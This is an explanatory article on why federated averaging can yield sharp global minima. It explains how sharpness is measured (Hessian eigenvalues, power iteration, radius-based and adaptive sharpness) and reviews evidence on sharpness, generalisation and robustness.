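# Sharp minima in federated learning: why averaged models can be sharp, and what this means for generalisation and robustness

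## What are federated averaging, the loss landscape and a sharp minimum?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where it arose, such as on phones or in hospitals. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model computes, to a central server. The server averages the copies into one global model and sends that out for the next round. Averaging can produce a global model whose errors increase steeply when its weights change slightly, even if such changes have little effect on each client's model. Such a global model lies in a sharp minimum, and many researchers suspect that models in sharp minima do worse on new data and under noise.

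### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term federated learning along with its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. They had phones in mind. A phone uploads at perhaps 1 MB/s and joins in only while it is charging on unmetered wi-fi, so communication is scarce and computation nearly free. FedAvg therefore gives each client a good deal of work between messages:

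1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights w.
2. Each of these clients makes one or more passes over its own data in small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss (a measure of the model's error) rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way. The learning rate η sets the size of the move.
3. Client k returns its new weights wₖ.
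4. The server takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of examples nₖ, with n the total:

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

The aim is to lower the global loss f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Fₖ(w), where the local loss Fₖ is the average loss on client k's data. Step 4 is equivalent to subtracting from w the average of the differences w − wₖ. This average is called the pseudo-gradient because it is used in place of a gradient.

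Suppose a model has a single weight, w. Client A has 300 examples and the local loss ½(w − 4)², which is lowest at w = 4. Client B has 100 examples and the local loss 1.5w², which is lowest at w = 0. The server sends out w = 5, and each client takes two gradient steps on all its data with η = 0.1. A's slope at 5 is 1, so A moves to 4.9 and then to 4.81. B's slope at 5 is 15, so B moves to 3.5 and then to 2.45. The new global model is 0.75 × 4.81 + 0.25 × 2.45 = 4.22.

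If every client took just one such step, the average would equal one step of ordinary gradient descent on the global loss. Taking more local steps breaks that equivalence but greatly reduces the number of rounds needed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues reached 85% test accuracy after 2,000 rounds of FedAvg. Ordinary training took 197,500 updates to reach 86%, and in a federated setting each of those updates would have required a round.

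Averaging the weights of separately trained models can produce a bad model. The same paper reports a small experiment with two digit classifiers trained on separate sets of 600 images. Their average was a bad model when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same random weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. FedAvg relies on the second case, since all clients begin each round from the same global model.

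### Heterogeneous data and client drift

If clients received examples at random, each client's loss would be an unbiased estimate of the global loss. But real clients hold different kinds of data, since one person might photograph dogs and another food. McMahan and colleagues simulated this by sorting images of handwritten digits so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. For their convolutional network, extra local computation cut the number of rounds 35-fold on randomly assigned data but only 2.8-fold on the sorted data.

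*Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) proposed the method that most later experiments use to control heterogeneity. For each client, it draws a random mix of classes q from a Dirichlet distribution, Dir(αp), where p is the overall class mix and α the concentration, and then fills the client with images in those proportions. All clients approach the same mix as α grows, and each ends up with a single class as α goes to zero. With ten equally common classes, a client's share of any one class averages 10%, with a standard deviation of √(0.09/(α + 1)), which is about 1 percentage point at α = 1000 and 24 points at α = 0.5. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) treats α of 0.1 or less as extreme skew and values around 0.3 to 1 as medium.

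The Dirichlet parameter α strongly affects FedAvg's accuracy. In one of Hsu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, with 5 of 100 clients taking part per round, accuracy fell to around 35% as α shrank, against 86% for centralised training. But a Dirichlet split changes which classes each client holds and hardly affects how the images look. When *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) split the Tiny ImageNet photographs by visual features instead, the clients differed in those features nearly eighteen times as much as under a Dirichlet split with α = 0.1. The best aggregation method can also change when the data is split this way.

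*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) attributes the harm from heterogeneity to client drift. During local training, each client's model moves toward the optimum of that client's own loss. The averaged model therefore moves toward the mean of those optima, which is generally not the optimum of the global loss.

Clients A and B above show how taking more than one local step can move FedAvg away from the minimum of the global loss, which is at w = 2. If a round starts there and each client takes one local step, A moves to 2.2 and B to 1.4, and their weighted average is still 2. With two local steps, A reaches 2.38 and B reaches 0.98, and the average is 2.03. Over repeated rounds, the average settles at about 2.11 with two local steps and 2.67 with ten. As the number of local steps grows, this value approaches 3, the weighted mean of the clients' own optima.

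Nothing in this example is random, and both clients take part in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues proved more generally that drift persists even with full-data gradients and full participation. Smaller local steps reduce drift but slow training. They instead keep the local steps and correct each one, using an estimate of how far the client's direction departs from the average direction.

Drift explains why an averaged model misses the point of lowest loss, but how steep the loss is around that model depends on the shape of the loss landscape.

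### The loss as a surface

The loss at each setting of the weights can be treated as a height. Plotting these heights gives a curve for a model with one weight and a landscape of hills and valleys for a model with two. McMahan and colleagues' convolutional network has 1.66 million weights, so its landscape is impossible to picture, but the same definitions apply.

In one dimension the first derivative is the slope, and it is zero at a minimum. The second derivative is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Near a minimum w₀ with curvature c, a shift of the weight by δ gives

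L(w₀ + δ) ≈ L(w₀) + ½cδ²

The parabolas ½w² and 50w² have curvatures 1 and 100. Both have a minimum loss of zero at w = 0, so the two solutions can't be distinguished by their training loss. Moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.005 on the first parabola and 0.5 on the second. The first minimum is flat and the second is sharp, though these terms are relative because there is no agreed curvature at which a flat minimum becomes sharp.

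With many weights the slope becomes a list of slopes, the gradient g, and the curvature becomes a table of second derivatives, the Hessian H. For a small change δ,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions that one can treat separately, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. At a minimum the gradient term is zero, so the loss rises fastest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and a small weight change of length ρ can raise the loss by at most about ½λ_max·ρ².

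Adding the two parabolas gives ½w₁² + 50w₂², a ravine whose Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 100. From the minimum, a step of 0.1 along the floor raises the loss by 0.005, while a step of 0.1 up the wall raises it by 0.5. The loss around a trained network looks more like a ravine than a round pit. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, sampled the loss around sharp solutions and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, for example 5% of the dimensions, and stayed relatively flat in most other directions. The same model can therefore look flat under a random nudge to its weights and sharp under a worst-case one. The Hessian of that 1.66-million-weight network would also have nearly 2.8 trillion entries, so measuring sharpness requires specialised methods.

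### The conjecture that flat minima generalise better

A model generalises if it does well on data it has not seen. The generalisation gap is its expected loss on new data minus its loss on the training data. The idea that flatness narrows this gap goes back to the 1990s, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and a longer article, *Flat Minima* (1997). They define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant.

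Their argument is based on the number of bits needed to describe a network. If a rise in loss of 0.005 is acceptable, the weight can be anywhere within 0.1 of the minimum on the flat parabola, but must be within 0.01 on the sharp one. The sharp solution therefore needs ten times the precision, or about 3.3 more bits for that weight. By the minimum description length principle, models that take fewer bits to describe tend to generalise better, so networks at flat minima should overfit less.

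A second argument starts from the fact that the loss curve for new data differs slightly from the one for training data. Suppose it is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1. A model at the training minimum then has a loss of 0.005 on new data if the minimum is flat and 0.5 if it is sharp. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape and that sharp and flat minima shift by the same amount, and neither has to be true.

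Keskar and colleagues brought the idea into modern deep learning by training six networks with small batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Practitioners already knew that large batches gave worse test accuracy. On the deeper of two CIFAR-100 networks, both versions fitted over 99% of the training data, but test accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones. Their sharpness score, which measures how far the loss can rise within a small box around the solution, was about 13 with small batches and 422 with large ones. All six networks showed the same pattern.

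That is a correlation, because the experimenters changed batch size, and sharpness and accuracy both changed with it. The dispute is still open. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites theory and experiments in which sharp minima generalise well, and others in which flatness is associated with worse generalisation. The claim that flat minima generalise better is a conjecture until the evidence on both sides has been weighed.

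### Sharpness-aware minimisation

It was a productive conjecture all the same. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned it into a training method, SAM. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

The inner maximum is the worst loss within distance ρ of w. Finding it exactly would be expensive, so SAM treats the loss as a straight slope over that short distance, where the worst direction is simply uphill. Each update then has two steps:

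1. Compute the gradient g at w and form the uphill move ε = ρ·g/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at w + ε and apply it to the original weights: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε).

The uphill point is used only to compute a gradient, and the descent step starts from w. Each update requires two gradient computations instead of one.

The two parabolas show why SAM can settle in a wide valley but not in a narrow one. The weight starts at 0.01, with η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the default value Foret and colleagues recommend. On the sharp parabola, ordinary gradient descent reaches the bottom in one step. SAM instead uses the slope at 0.06, which is 6, and lands on the opposite wall at −0.05. Its next step takes it to 0.05, and it then alternates between these two points. On the flat parabola, the slope at 0.06 is only 0.06, so SAM moves slowly down and stays within 0.001 of the bottom.

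Foret and colleagues motivate the objective with a bound. With high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within distance ρ of the current weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ. This upper bound does not prove that a flatter model will do better, since the true loss may be far below it. The experiments were more persuasive. On CIFAR-100, SAM cut the test error of a wide residual network from 18.8% to 16.5%, even though the ordinary runs trained for twice as long to make up for SAM's extra computation.

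### How the question reached federated learning

Two groups independently brought these ideas to federated learning in 2022. Caldarola, Caputo and Ciccone (2022), in *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning by Seeking Flat Minima*, examined the loss surface and the Hessian of FedAvg models. They found that with very heterogeneous data, clients reached wide minima on their own narrow tasks, while the averaged model was in a much steeper region. Qu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Federated Learning via Sharpness Aware Minimization*, argued from optimisation theory that ordinary local training easily leads the global model to a sharp minimum. Both groups had the clients train with SAM, a method now known as FedSAM. Each client computes its uphill step on its own loss, so FedSAM directly flattens only the local loss.

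Whether that carries over to the averaged model is still an open question. *FedNSAM* (2026) reports that under high heterogeneity, FedSAM finds flat minima on the clients but produces a global model that is not flat. *FedVSSAM* (Xiao, Gao and Li, 2026) calls this mismatch "flatness incompatibility".

The problem also turned up in the fine-tuning of large pretrained models. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a large weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. Clients who want a formal privacy guarantee also clip the gradient of each example and add random noise before sending anything. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) traces the poor results of this combination to three problems: the gradients of A and B interfere with each other, the noise in the two matrices multiplies,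 and the aggregated model is sharp. The paper attributes the sharpness to averaging client matrices whose directions do not line up, and finds that privacy noise makes it worse.

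## How is the sharpness of a global model measured?

Researchers measure sharpness in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two models counts as sharper. Some measures describe the curvature of the loss at a point in weight space, and others describe how much the loss can rise within some distance of that point. In federated learning, researchers also choose whether to compute the loss on one client's data or on all clients' data.

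### Summaries of the Hessian's eigenvalues

A network with a million weights has a million Hessian eigenvalues, so most papers reduce them to one number:

- λ_max is the curvature in the steepest direction.
- The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature over all directions.
- λ_max/λ₅ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the fifth largest.

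According to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026), sharpness is still usually measured by the eigenvalues or trace of the Hessian, and the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, matters more for generalisation. Three invented models with six weights each, all at a minimum, show how much these measures can conflict. The last two columns give the rise in loss after a weight change of length 0.1.

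| Model | Eigenvalues | λ_max | Trace | λ_max/λ₅ | Worst rise | Average rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | one of 100, five of 1 | 100 | 105 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.088 |
| Q | six of 100 | 100 | 600 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | one of 10, five of 0.1 | 10 | 10.5 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.009 |

λ_max is the same for P and Q, although a random weight change does far more damage to Q. The trace separates them, but a model with six eigenvalues of 17.5 would have the same trace as P and less than a fifth of its steepest curvature. The ratio is the odd one out. It is lowest for Q, which is steep in every direction, and equal for P and R, although R is ten times flatter than P throughout.

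λ_max and the trace also disagree for trained models. *Local Learning Matters* (Mendieta, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measured both for averaged models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Two training methods produced models with almost the same λ_max (216 and 215) but different traces (5,468 and 3,970).

It is still worth measuring more than λ_max, because λ_max may partly reflect the learning rate. On a parabola with curvature c, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηc|, so training is unstable if c exceeds 2/η. *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) conjectures that this instability keeps training out of regions where λ_max is above a ceiling, which depends on the learning rate and batch size, and that the other eigenvalues are less affected. If so, two federated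 methods could differ in λ_max just because their learning rates were tuned differently.

Foret and colleagues use λ_max/λ₅ to describe the bulk of the spectrum, but the ratio is easy to misread. When Caldarola and colleagues averaged global models over many rounds, λ_max rose in some settings while the ratio fell. λ₅ must have risen too, because it equals λ_max divided by the ratio. This is evidence against their conclusion that the bulk of the spectrum lay in a region of lower curvature.

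### Power iteration

Nobody needs to write out the Hessian to find λ_max. The product Hv, for a vector v as long as the list of weights, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, compute it by taking the gradient g, forming the single number gᵀv and differentiating that with respect to the weights. This costs about as much as one ordinary gradient computation. Power iteration then finds λ_max as follows:

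1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Hv. The number vᵀHv is the current estimate of λ_max.
3. Divide Hv by its length to get the new v, and repeat from step 2 until the estimate settles.

Each multiplication by H stretches the part of v along the steepest eigenvector more than any other part, so v turns toward that eigenvector. For the ravine ½w₁² + 50w₂², which has eigenvalues 1 and 100, starting with v = (0.71, 0.71) gives an estimate of 50.5. After one multiplication and rescaling to unit length, v is (0.01, 1.00) and the estimate is 99.99. Convergence is slower if the two largest eigenvalues are close together. Away from a minimum, the method can settle on a negative eigenvalue if it has the largest absolute value.

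Hutchinson's method estimates the trace without iteration. It draws many random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1, computes vᵀHv for each, and averages the results. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), vᵀHv is 4 or 0 with equal probability, so the average approaches the trace, 2. Yao and colleagues also use Hessian-vector products to estimate the whole distribution of eigenvalues, since the top few may not be representative in a network with millions of weights.

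### Computing λ_max across clients

In federated learning no one holds all the data, but the global loss is a weighted sum of the clients' losses, and so are its second derivatives:

H = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Hₖ, and therefore Hv = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Hₖv

The clients can run power iteration together. The server sends out the global weights once, and then a vector v at each iteration. Client k computes Hₖv on its own data and returns it. The server takes the weighted average of these products, uses it to estimate λ_max, then rescales it and sends it out as the next v. Each iteration takes one exchange, with messages the size of the model.

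Clients could also send whole Hessians, but *FedNL* (2021), which develops a training method based on client Hessians, says this requires an extreme amount of communication. For the 1.66-million-weight network of McMahan and colleagues, one vector of 32-bit numbers is 6.6 megabytes and takes about seven seconds to upload at 1 MB/s. Uploading half the Hessian, which is enough because the matrix is symmetric, would take two months. The trace requires even less communication than a vector if all clients generate the same random vectors from a shared seed, since each client then returns only one number per vector.

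If clients report their own λ_max, the server's weighted average of those values is only an upper bound on the global λ_max at the same model weights. Suppose two equally weighted clients have diagonal Hessians, one with entries 100 and 1 and the other with entries 1 and 100. Each client's λ_max is 100, so the average is also 100, but both diagonal entries of the global Hessian are 50.5, so the global λ_max is 50.5.

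This inequality helps explain a result that otherwise looks paradoxical. Caldarola and colleagues measured a λ_max of at most 14 for the clients, each at its own weights after local training, and about 94 for the global model at the averaged weights. If both figures refer to the clients' training data, then the clients' own λ_max values at the averaged weights must average at least about 94, so their losses are on average much sharper there than at the weights where local training ended.

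When only a random sample of clients participates, the measured λ_max is too high on average, for the same reason. In the two-client example, sampling either client alone gives 100. The trace does not have this bias. The measurement is also distorted if different clients respond at successive iterations, because the server then multiplies by a different matrix each time.

Mendieta and colleagues also compare different clients' Hessians, using only the diagonals. One score is the squared difference between the norms of two clients' diagonals, and another is the cosine of the angle between the diagonals. Across six training methods, the cosine varied only from 0.96 to 0.99, while the squared difference varied more than fivefold.

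### Sharpness at radius ρ

Curvature describes an infinitesimal neighbourhood. Sharpness at radius ρ describes one of a definite size:

S(w) = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)

For small ρ, a Taylor expansion of the kind in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) shows that the loss rises by at most about ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²λ_max within distance ρ of the current weights, where g is the gradient and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. At a minimum of the loss, g is zero and only the curvature term remains. Elsewhere, the gradient term dominates when ρ is small, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*.

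That matters for FedAvg because client drift can move the averaged model away from the minimum. In the earlier example, drift moved the average of clients A and B from the minimum at w = 2 to about 2.67. The curvature is 1.5 at both points, but at radius 0.05 the sharpness is 0.0019 at w = 2 and 0.052 at w = 2.67, nearly 28 times as much. By this measure, drift makes a model look sharper even when the curvature stays the same.

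The maximum is also hard to find, and a single uphill step, as in SAM, can miss it. Just off the bottom of the ravine, at (0.001, 0), the gradient points along the floor, so the step misses the wall, where the loss rises about a hundred times as much. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so it gives no direction for the step. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) similarly argues that SAM's step reduces λ_max effectively only if it lines up well with the top eigenvector. Andriushchenko and colleagues search for the maximum with repeated gradient steps and find that 20 are typically enough. In a federated setting, each of those steps on the global loss would require an exchange between the server and the clients.

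Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, show that the rise in loss in the worst direction, in the gradient direction and in an average direction are different measures of sharpness, even in theory. Among solutions with the lowest possible loss, and for very small ρ, minimising the worst-direction rise selects the one with the smallest λ_max, and minimising the average rise selects the one with the smallest Hessian trace. Minimising the rise along the gradient selects the one whose smallest non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is lowest, but that eigenvalue doesn't measure the curvature in the steepest directions.

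The symbol ρ has two meanings. In the definition above, it is the length of the whole weight change. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' definition of average sharpness, it is the standard deviation of the random noise added to each weight, before any rescaling. With 1.66 million weights and ρ = 0.05, that noise has a length of about 64, rather than 0.05.

### Shared and separate perturbations

For a global model the maximum can go in two places. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, distinguish two worst-case losses, where pᵢ is client i's weight in the average and fᵢ its loss:

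shared: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ(w + ε)

separate: Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over ‖εᵢ‖ ≤ ρ of fᵢ(w + εᵢ))

The shared version applies one weight change to the global model and measures the average loss across clients. The separate version uses, for each client, the weight change that is worst for that client's data. No shared change can raise a client's loss more than that client's own worst change, so the shared loss never exceeds the separate loss. The two are equal exactly when one change is worst for every client with nonzero weight in the average.

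To first order in ρ, the gap between them is

ρ · (Σᵢ pᵢ‖∇fᵢ(w)‖ − ‖∇f(w)‖)

Sun and Tao prove that the error of this approximation is at most Lρ², where L bounds how fast the clients' gradients change. The gap is zero to first order if all the clients' gradients point the same way, and large if large gradients cancel each other out. At a minimum of the global loss, the clients' gradients cancel completely, so the gap there depends only on how large they are.

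Their example has two equally weighted clients with losses ½(w + 1)² and ½(w − 1)². The global loss is ½(w² + 1), which has its minimum of 0.5 at w = 0. With ρ = 0.4, a shared change moves the model from there to 0.4 or −0.4, and the global loss becomes ½(1 + 0.16) = 0.58. Separate changes move each client's model 0.4 further from that client's optimum, and each loss becomes ½ × 1.4² = 0.98. The gap between 0.98 and 0.58 is 0.4, which matches the formula.

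Subtracting the starting loss of 0.5 gives a sharpness of 0.08 for the shared version and 0.48 for the separate one, which is six times as large. At ρ = 0.05, the separate version's sharpness is 41 times as large, because at this point the rise in loss shrinks with ρ² in the shared version but only with ρ in the separate one. Both worst-case losses are still lowest at w = 0, so a large gap in sharpness does not necessarily mean that training on the separate version would lead to a different solution.

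For Sun and Tao, the choice between the shared and separate versions depends on how the model is used. The shared version applies when a server deploys one global model, because any disturbance to its weights reaches every client. The separate version suits cases where each client's copy may change in its own way.

Published measures do not always distinguish between the two. Xiao and colleagues take one gradient step on each client, record the rise in that client's loss, and use the mean of these rises as a proxy for global flatness. They separately define flatness incompatibility as the variance of the rises across clients. In Sun and Tao's example, both clients have a rise of 0.48, so the variance is zero even though their gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

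The same ambiguity exists in centralised training. Andriushchenko and colleagues define sharpness on small random sets of m training examples, find the worst weight change for each set and average the resulting increases in loss. A smaller m tends to give a higher figure because the weight changes can be fitted more closely to the data, as they can with more clients in the separate version.

### The rescaling objection

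Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should return the input unchanged. On an input of 1 its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Any two weights whose product is 1 fit perfectly and compute the same function. At such a point the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂², so λ_max and the trace both equal w₁² + w₂². Both measures are 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so the second model is about fifty times sharper than the first even though it gives the same output for every input.

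Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this holds for a common type of real network, which uses rectified linear units. These units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into such units by a positive number and dividing the weights out of them by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. They showed that this rescaling can turn any minimum with a non-zero Hessian into an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large λ_max. The trace grows too, and in deeper networks many eigenvalues can grow at once.

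Sharpness at a fixed radius has the same weakness. If we rescale the toy network to (0.05, 20), a change of 0.05 can set w₁, and therefore the output, to zero. Generalisation depends only on the function, which rescaling doesn't change, so none of these numbers can determine how well a model generalises.

Ordinary training also produces differences in scale. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192, and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, the small-batch solution looked sharper instead. Small batches gave better test accuracy both times. The reversal came from the size of the weights, because training with small batches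 takes more steps and so weight decay shrinks the weights more. Federated methods that differ in weight decay or in the number of local steps could produce the same artefact.

The objection concerns generalisation. The model at (10, 0.1) is still more sensitive than the one at (1, 1) to weight noise of a fixed size. Raising w₂ by 0.1 doubles the output at (10, 0.1) but increases it by only 10% at (1, 1).

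### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, respond by letting each weight move in proportion to its own size. Their adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all weight changes ε with

√(Σᵢ (εᵢ/|wᵢ|)²) ≤ ρ

For small ρ, adaptive sharpness at a minimum equals ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian, in which the entry in row i and column j is multiplied by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. At (10, 0.1), the entries 0.01, 1, 1 and 100 all become 1. At (1, 1), the entries are already 1 and rescaling leaves them unchanged, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both points. Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness does not change under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. Andriushchenko and colleagues confirm that this holds for the main rescalings in residual networks and, to a close approximation, in vision transformers.

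This answers the objection for rescaling, but the theorem does not cover the smooth non-linear changes of variables that Dinh and colleagues also consider. Those changes can make one minimum flatter and another sharper without affecting any prediction.

Adaptive sharpness also keeps a weight of exactly zero fixed, so the sharp parabola 50w² has an adaptive sharpness of zero at its minimum, while the identically shaped parabola 50(w − 1)² does not. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each |wᵢ| for stability, though the measure then loses some of its invariance. They also note that biases, the constants that a network adds to its sums, can shift without changing the function, and that a measure unaffected by such shifts must not scale the perturbation of a bias by the bias's size.

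Adaptive sharpness also depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in correct answers. For example, a model with the loss log(1 + e^(−w)) on a single input classifies that input correctly whenever w is positive. Doubling w from 5 to 10 leaves the classification unchanged but divides the adaptive curvature, w² times the second derivative, by about 37. Andriushchenko and colleagues address this by dividing the outputs by their standard deviation across classes before computing the loss.

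### Two-dimensional loss plots

Many federated papers support their claims with a plot of the loss surface, L(w + aδ + bγ), as a and b vary, where δ and γ are two fixed directions in weight space. Unscaled random directions reintroduce the scale problem, so Li and colleagues rescale each direction filter by filter. A filter is a group of weights that produces one output, and they scale its part of the direction to the same length as the filter. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that the loss still explodes in plots of some networks, because a layer's outputs can change uncontrollably even when its weights do not.

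Two directions are also very few. By a formula that Li and colleagues quote, a random direction in a space of 1.66 million dimensions has a typical cosine of about 0.0006 with any given eigenvector. An eigenvalue of 100 then adds only about 0.00006 to the plotted curvature per unit of length. A plot along random directions therefore shows roughly the average curvature and may not show a narrow wall. *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) adds that the result depends on which random directions are drawn. Mendieta and colleagues instead plot along the top two eigenvectors, which shows the steepest walls but little of the rest.

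### What a report of sharpness must state

A sharpness value is only meaningful if we know which weights it was measured at. These may be a client's weights after local training or the global weights after averaging, and the training round also matters.

Measured sharpness also depends on which data is used. One client's loss, the pooled loss and an average of separate client measurements give different values. Evaluating the Hessian on all the data takes a lot of compute, so it is common to use a subsample. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) used 50% of the data in some experiments and 10% in others. Subsampling examples biases λ_max upward, as subsampling clients does, so comparisons should at least use the same sample size, and preferably the same sample.

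Sharpness can be measured on the training or test loss, with or without weight decay. Andriushchenko and colleagues always use the same training examples, without the random crops and flips common in training. Weight decay acts like a penalty that adds a small constant to every eigenvalue. A constant of 0.0005 barely changes λ_max, but over 1.66 million weights it adds 830 to the trace.

A report of sharpness at radius ρ needs to state the value of ρ, how length is measured, how the maximum was found, and whether the perturbation is shared or separate. It also needs to state the parametrisation, including the architecture and any rescaling. Foret and colleagues removed batch normalisation before computing eigenvalues because it rescales a layer's outputs during training and makes the eigenvalues harder to interpret. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only models on the same loss surface,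 which rules out comparing different architectures. For FedAvg on CIFAR-100, Mendieta and colleagues found a λ_max of 297 and Caldarola and colleagues found about 94, but the two figures can't be compared because the networks, numbers of clients and data splits all differed.

Reports of sharpness should include the size of the global gradient, which shows whether the model is at a minimum. Caldarola and colleagues found that with very heterogeneous data the global model had not reached a low-loss region by the end of training. Their λ_max of about 94 is probably the curvature on a slope rather than at a minimum.

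## Why can averaging flat client models give a sharp global model?

A client's model can be flat just because the client's task is easy. The averaged model has a harder task. Its weights also differ from those where each client finished training, and the clients' losses may be steeper at the averaged weights. But averaging can also make a model flatter, and the two most relevant sets of measurements conflict.

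### The 2022 measurement

Caldarola and colleagues gave each of 100 clients 500 training images from CIFAR-100. With α = 0, each client's images all came from one class, and with α = 1000, every client had nearly the same mix of classes. They trained a small convolutional network for 20,000 rounds, with 5, 10 or 20 clients per round. In the standard setting, each participating client made one pass over its images in batches of 64 (eight steps), with a learning rate of 0.01.

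With one class per client, λ_max was at most 14 for the client models on their own data and about 94 for the global model. Caldarola and colleagues attribute the low client values to how simple it is to learn a single class, and the high global value to averaging.

Heterogeneous data can't be the whole cause, because the global model was just as sharp without it. The accuracies in this table are for 5 clients per round.

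| Local training | λ_max, α = 0 | λ_max, α = 1000 | Accuracy, α = 0 | Accuracy, α = 1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pass | 93.5 | 106.1 | 30.3% | 49.9% |
| Two passes | 110.6 | 118.4 | 24.9% | 48.7% |

Heterogeneity made the client models flatter, with a much lower λ_max when each client had only one class than when clients had mixed data. The gap between 14 and 94 is so wide because the client models were unusually flat, not because the global model was unusually sharp.

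The same group returned to the question in *Beyond Local Sharpness* (Caldarola, Cagnasso and colleagues, 2024), using the same data split and the same kind of network. The supplement to the 2025 conference version also covers the intermediate case. On CIFAR-100, FedAvg's global model had a λ_max of 66 at α = 0, 69 at α = 0.5 and 49 at α = 1000. This time the model was sharper when the data was heterogeneous, but about three quarters of the sharpness remained when the data was nearly homogeneous. On CIFAR-10, λ_max stayed between 63 and 71 for every α from 0 to 100.

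### The clients' losses must be steeper at the average

As the previous section noted, the average of the clients' λ_max is an upper bound on the global λ_max at the same weights. The reason is that the global curvature in any direction is the weighted average of the clients' curvatures in that direction, and none of those can exceed that client's λ_max. In the global model's steepest direction, this gives

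λ_max(H(w)) ≤ Σₖ pₖ · λ_max(Hₖ(w))

where pₖ is client k's weight in the average. If the 2022 figures all describe training data, the clients' λ_max therefore rose at least nearly sevenfold on average between the weights where each client stopped and the weights of the global model.

Client drift alone cannot produce such a rise. The two clients with parabolic losses from the first section have curvatures of 1 and 3 at every value of w. The first client has three times as many examples as the second, so the global curvature is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 however far the model drifts. The global curvature can rise only if the curvature of the clients' losses varies with w.

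### A worked example with cross-entropy

Cross-entropy has this property. As an illustration, take a model with a single weight w, the log-odds it gives to "dog" for every photograph. Client A has only dogs and client B only cats, so their losses are

A: log(1 + e^(−w)),  B: log(1 + e^w)

Both clients' losses have curvature p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to "dog". Suppose local training takes A to w = 4 and B to w = −4, where each model gives its own client's animal a probability of 98%. The curvature is 0.0177 at both endpoints. The average is w = 0, where p is 50% and the curvature is 0.25, about fourteen times as high.

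Yet w = 0 is also the minimum of the global loss, which is 0.69 there and 2.02 at either endpoint. Training on the pooled data would give the same weight and the same curvature, so the sharpness comes from the joint task rather than from averaging. The model cannot distinguish dogs from cats, so its loss is lowest when it assigns each class a probability of 0.5, which is where cross-entropy curves most.

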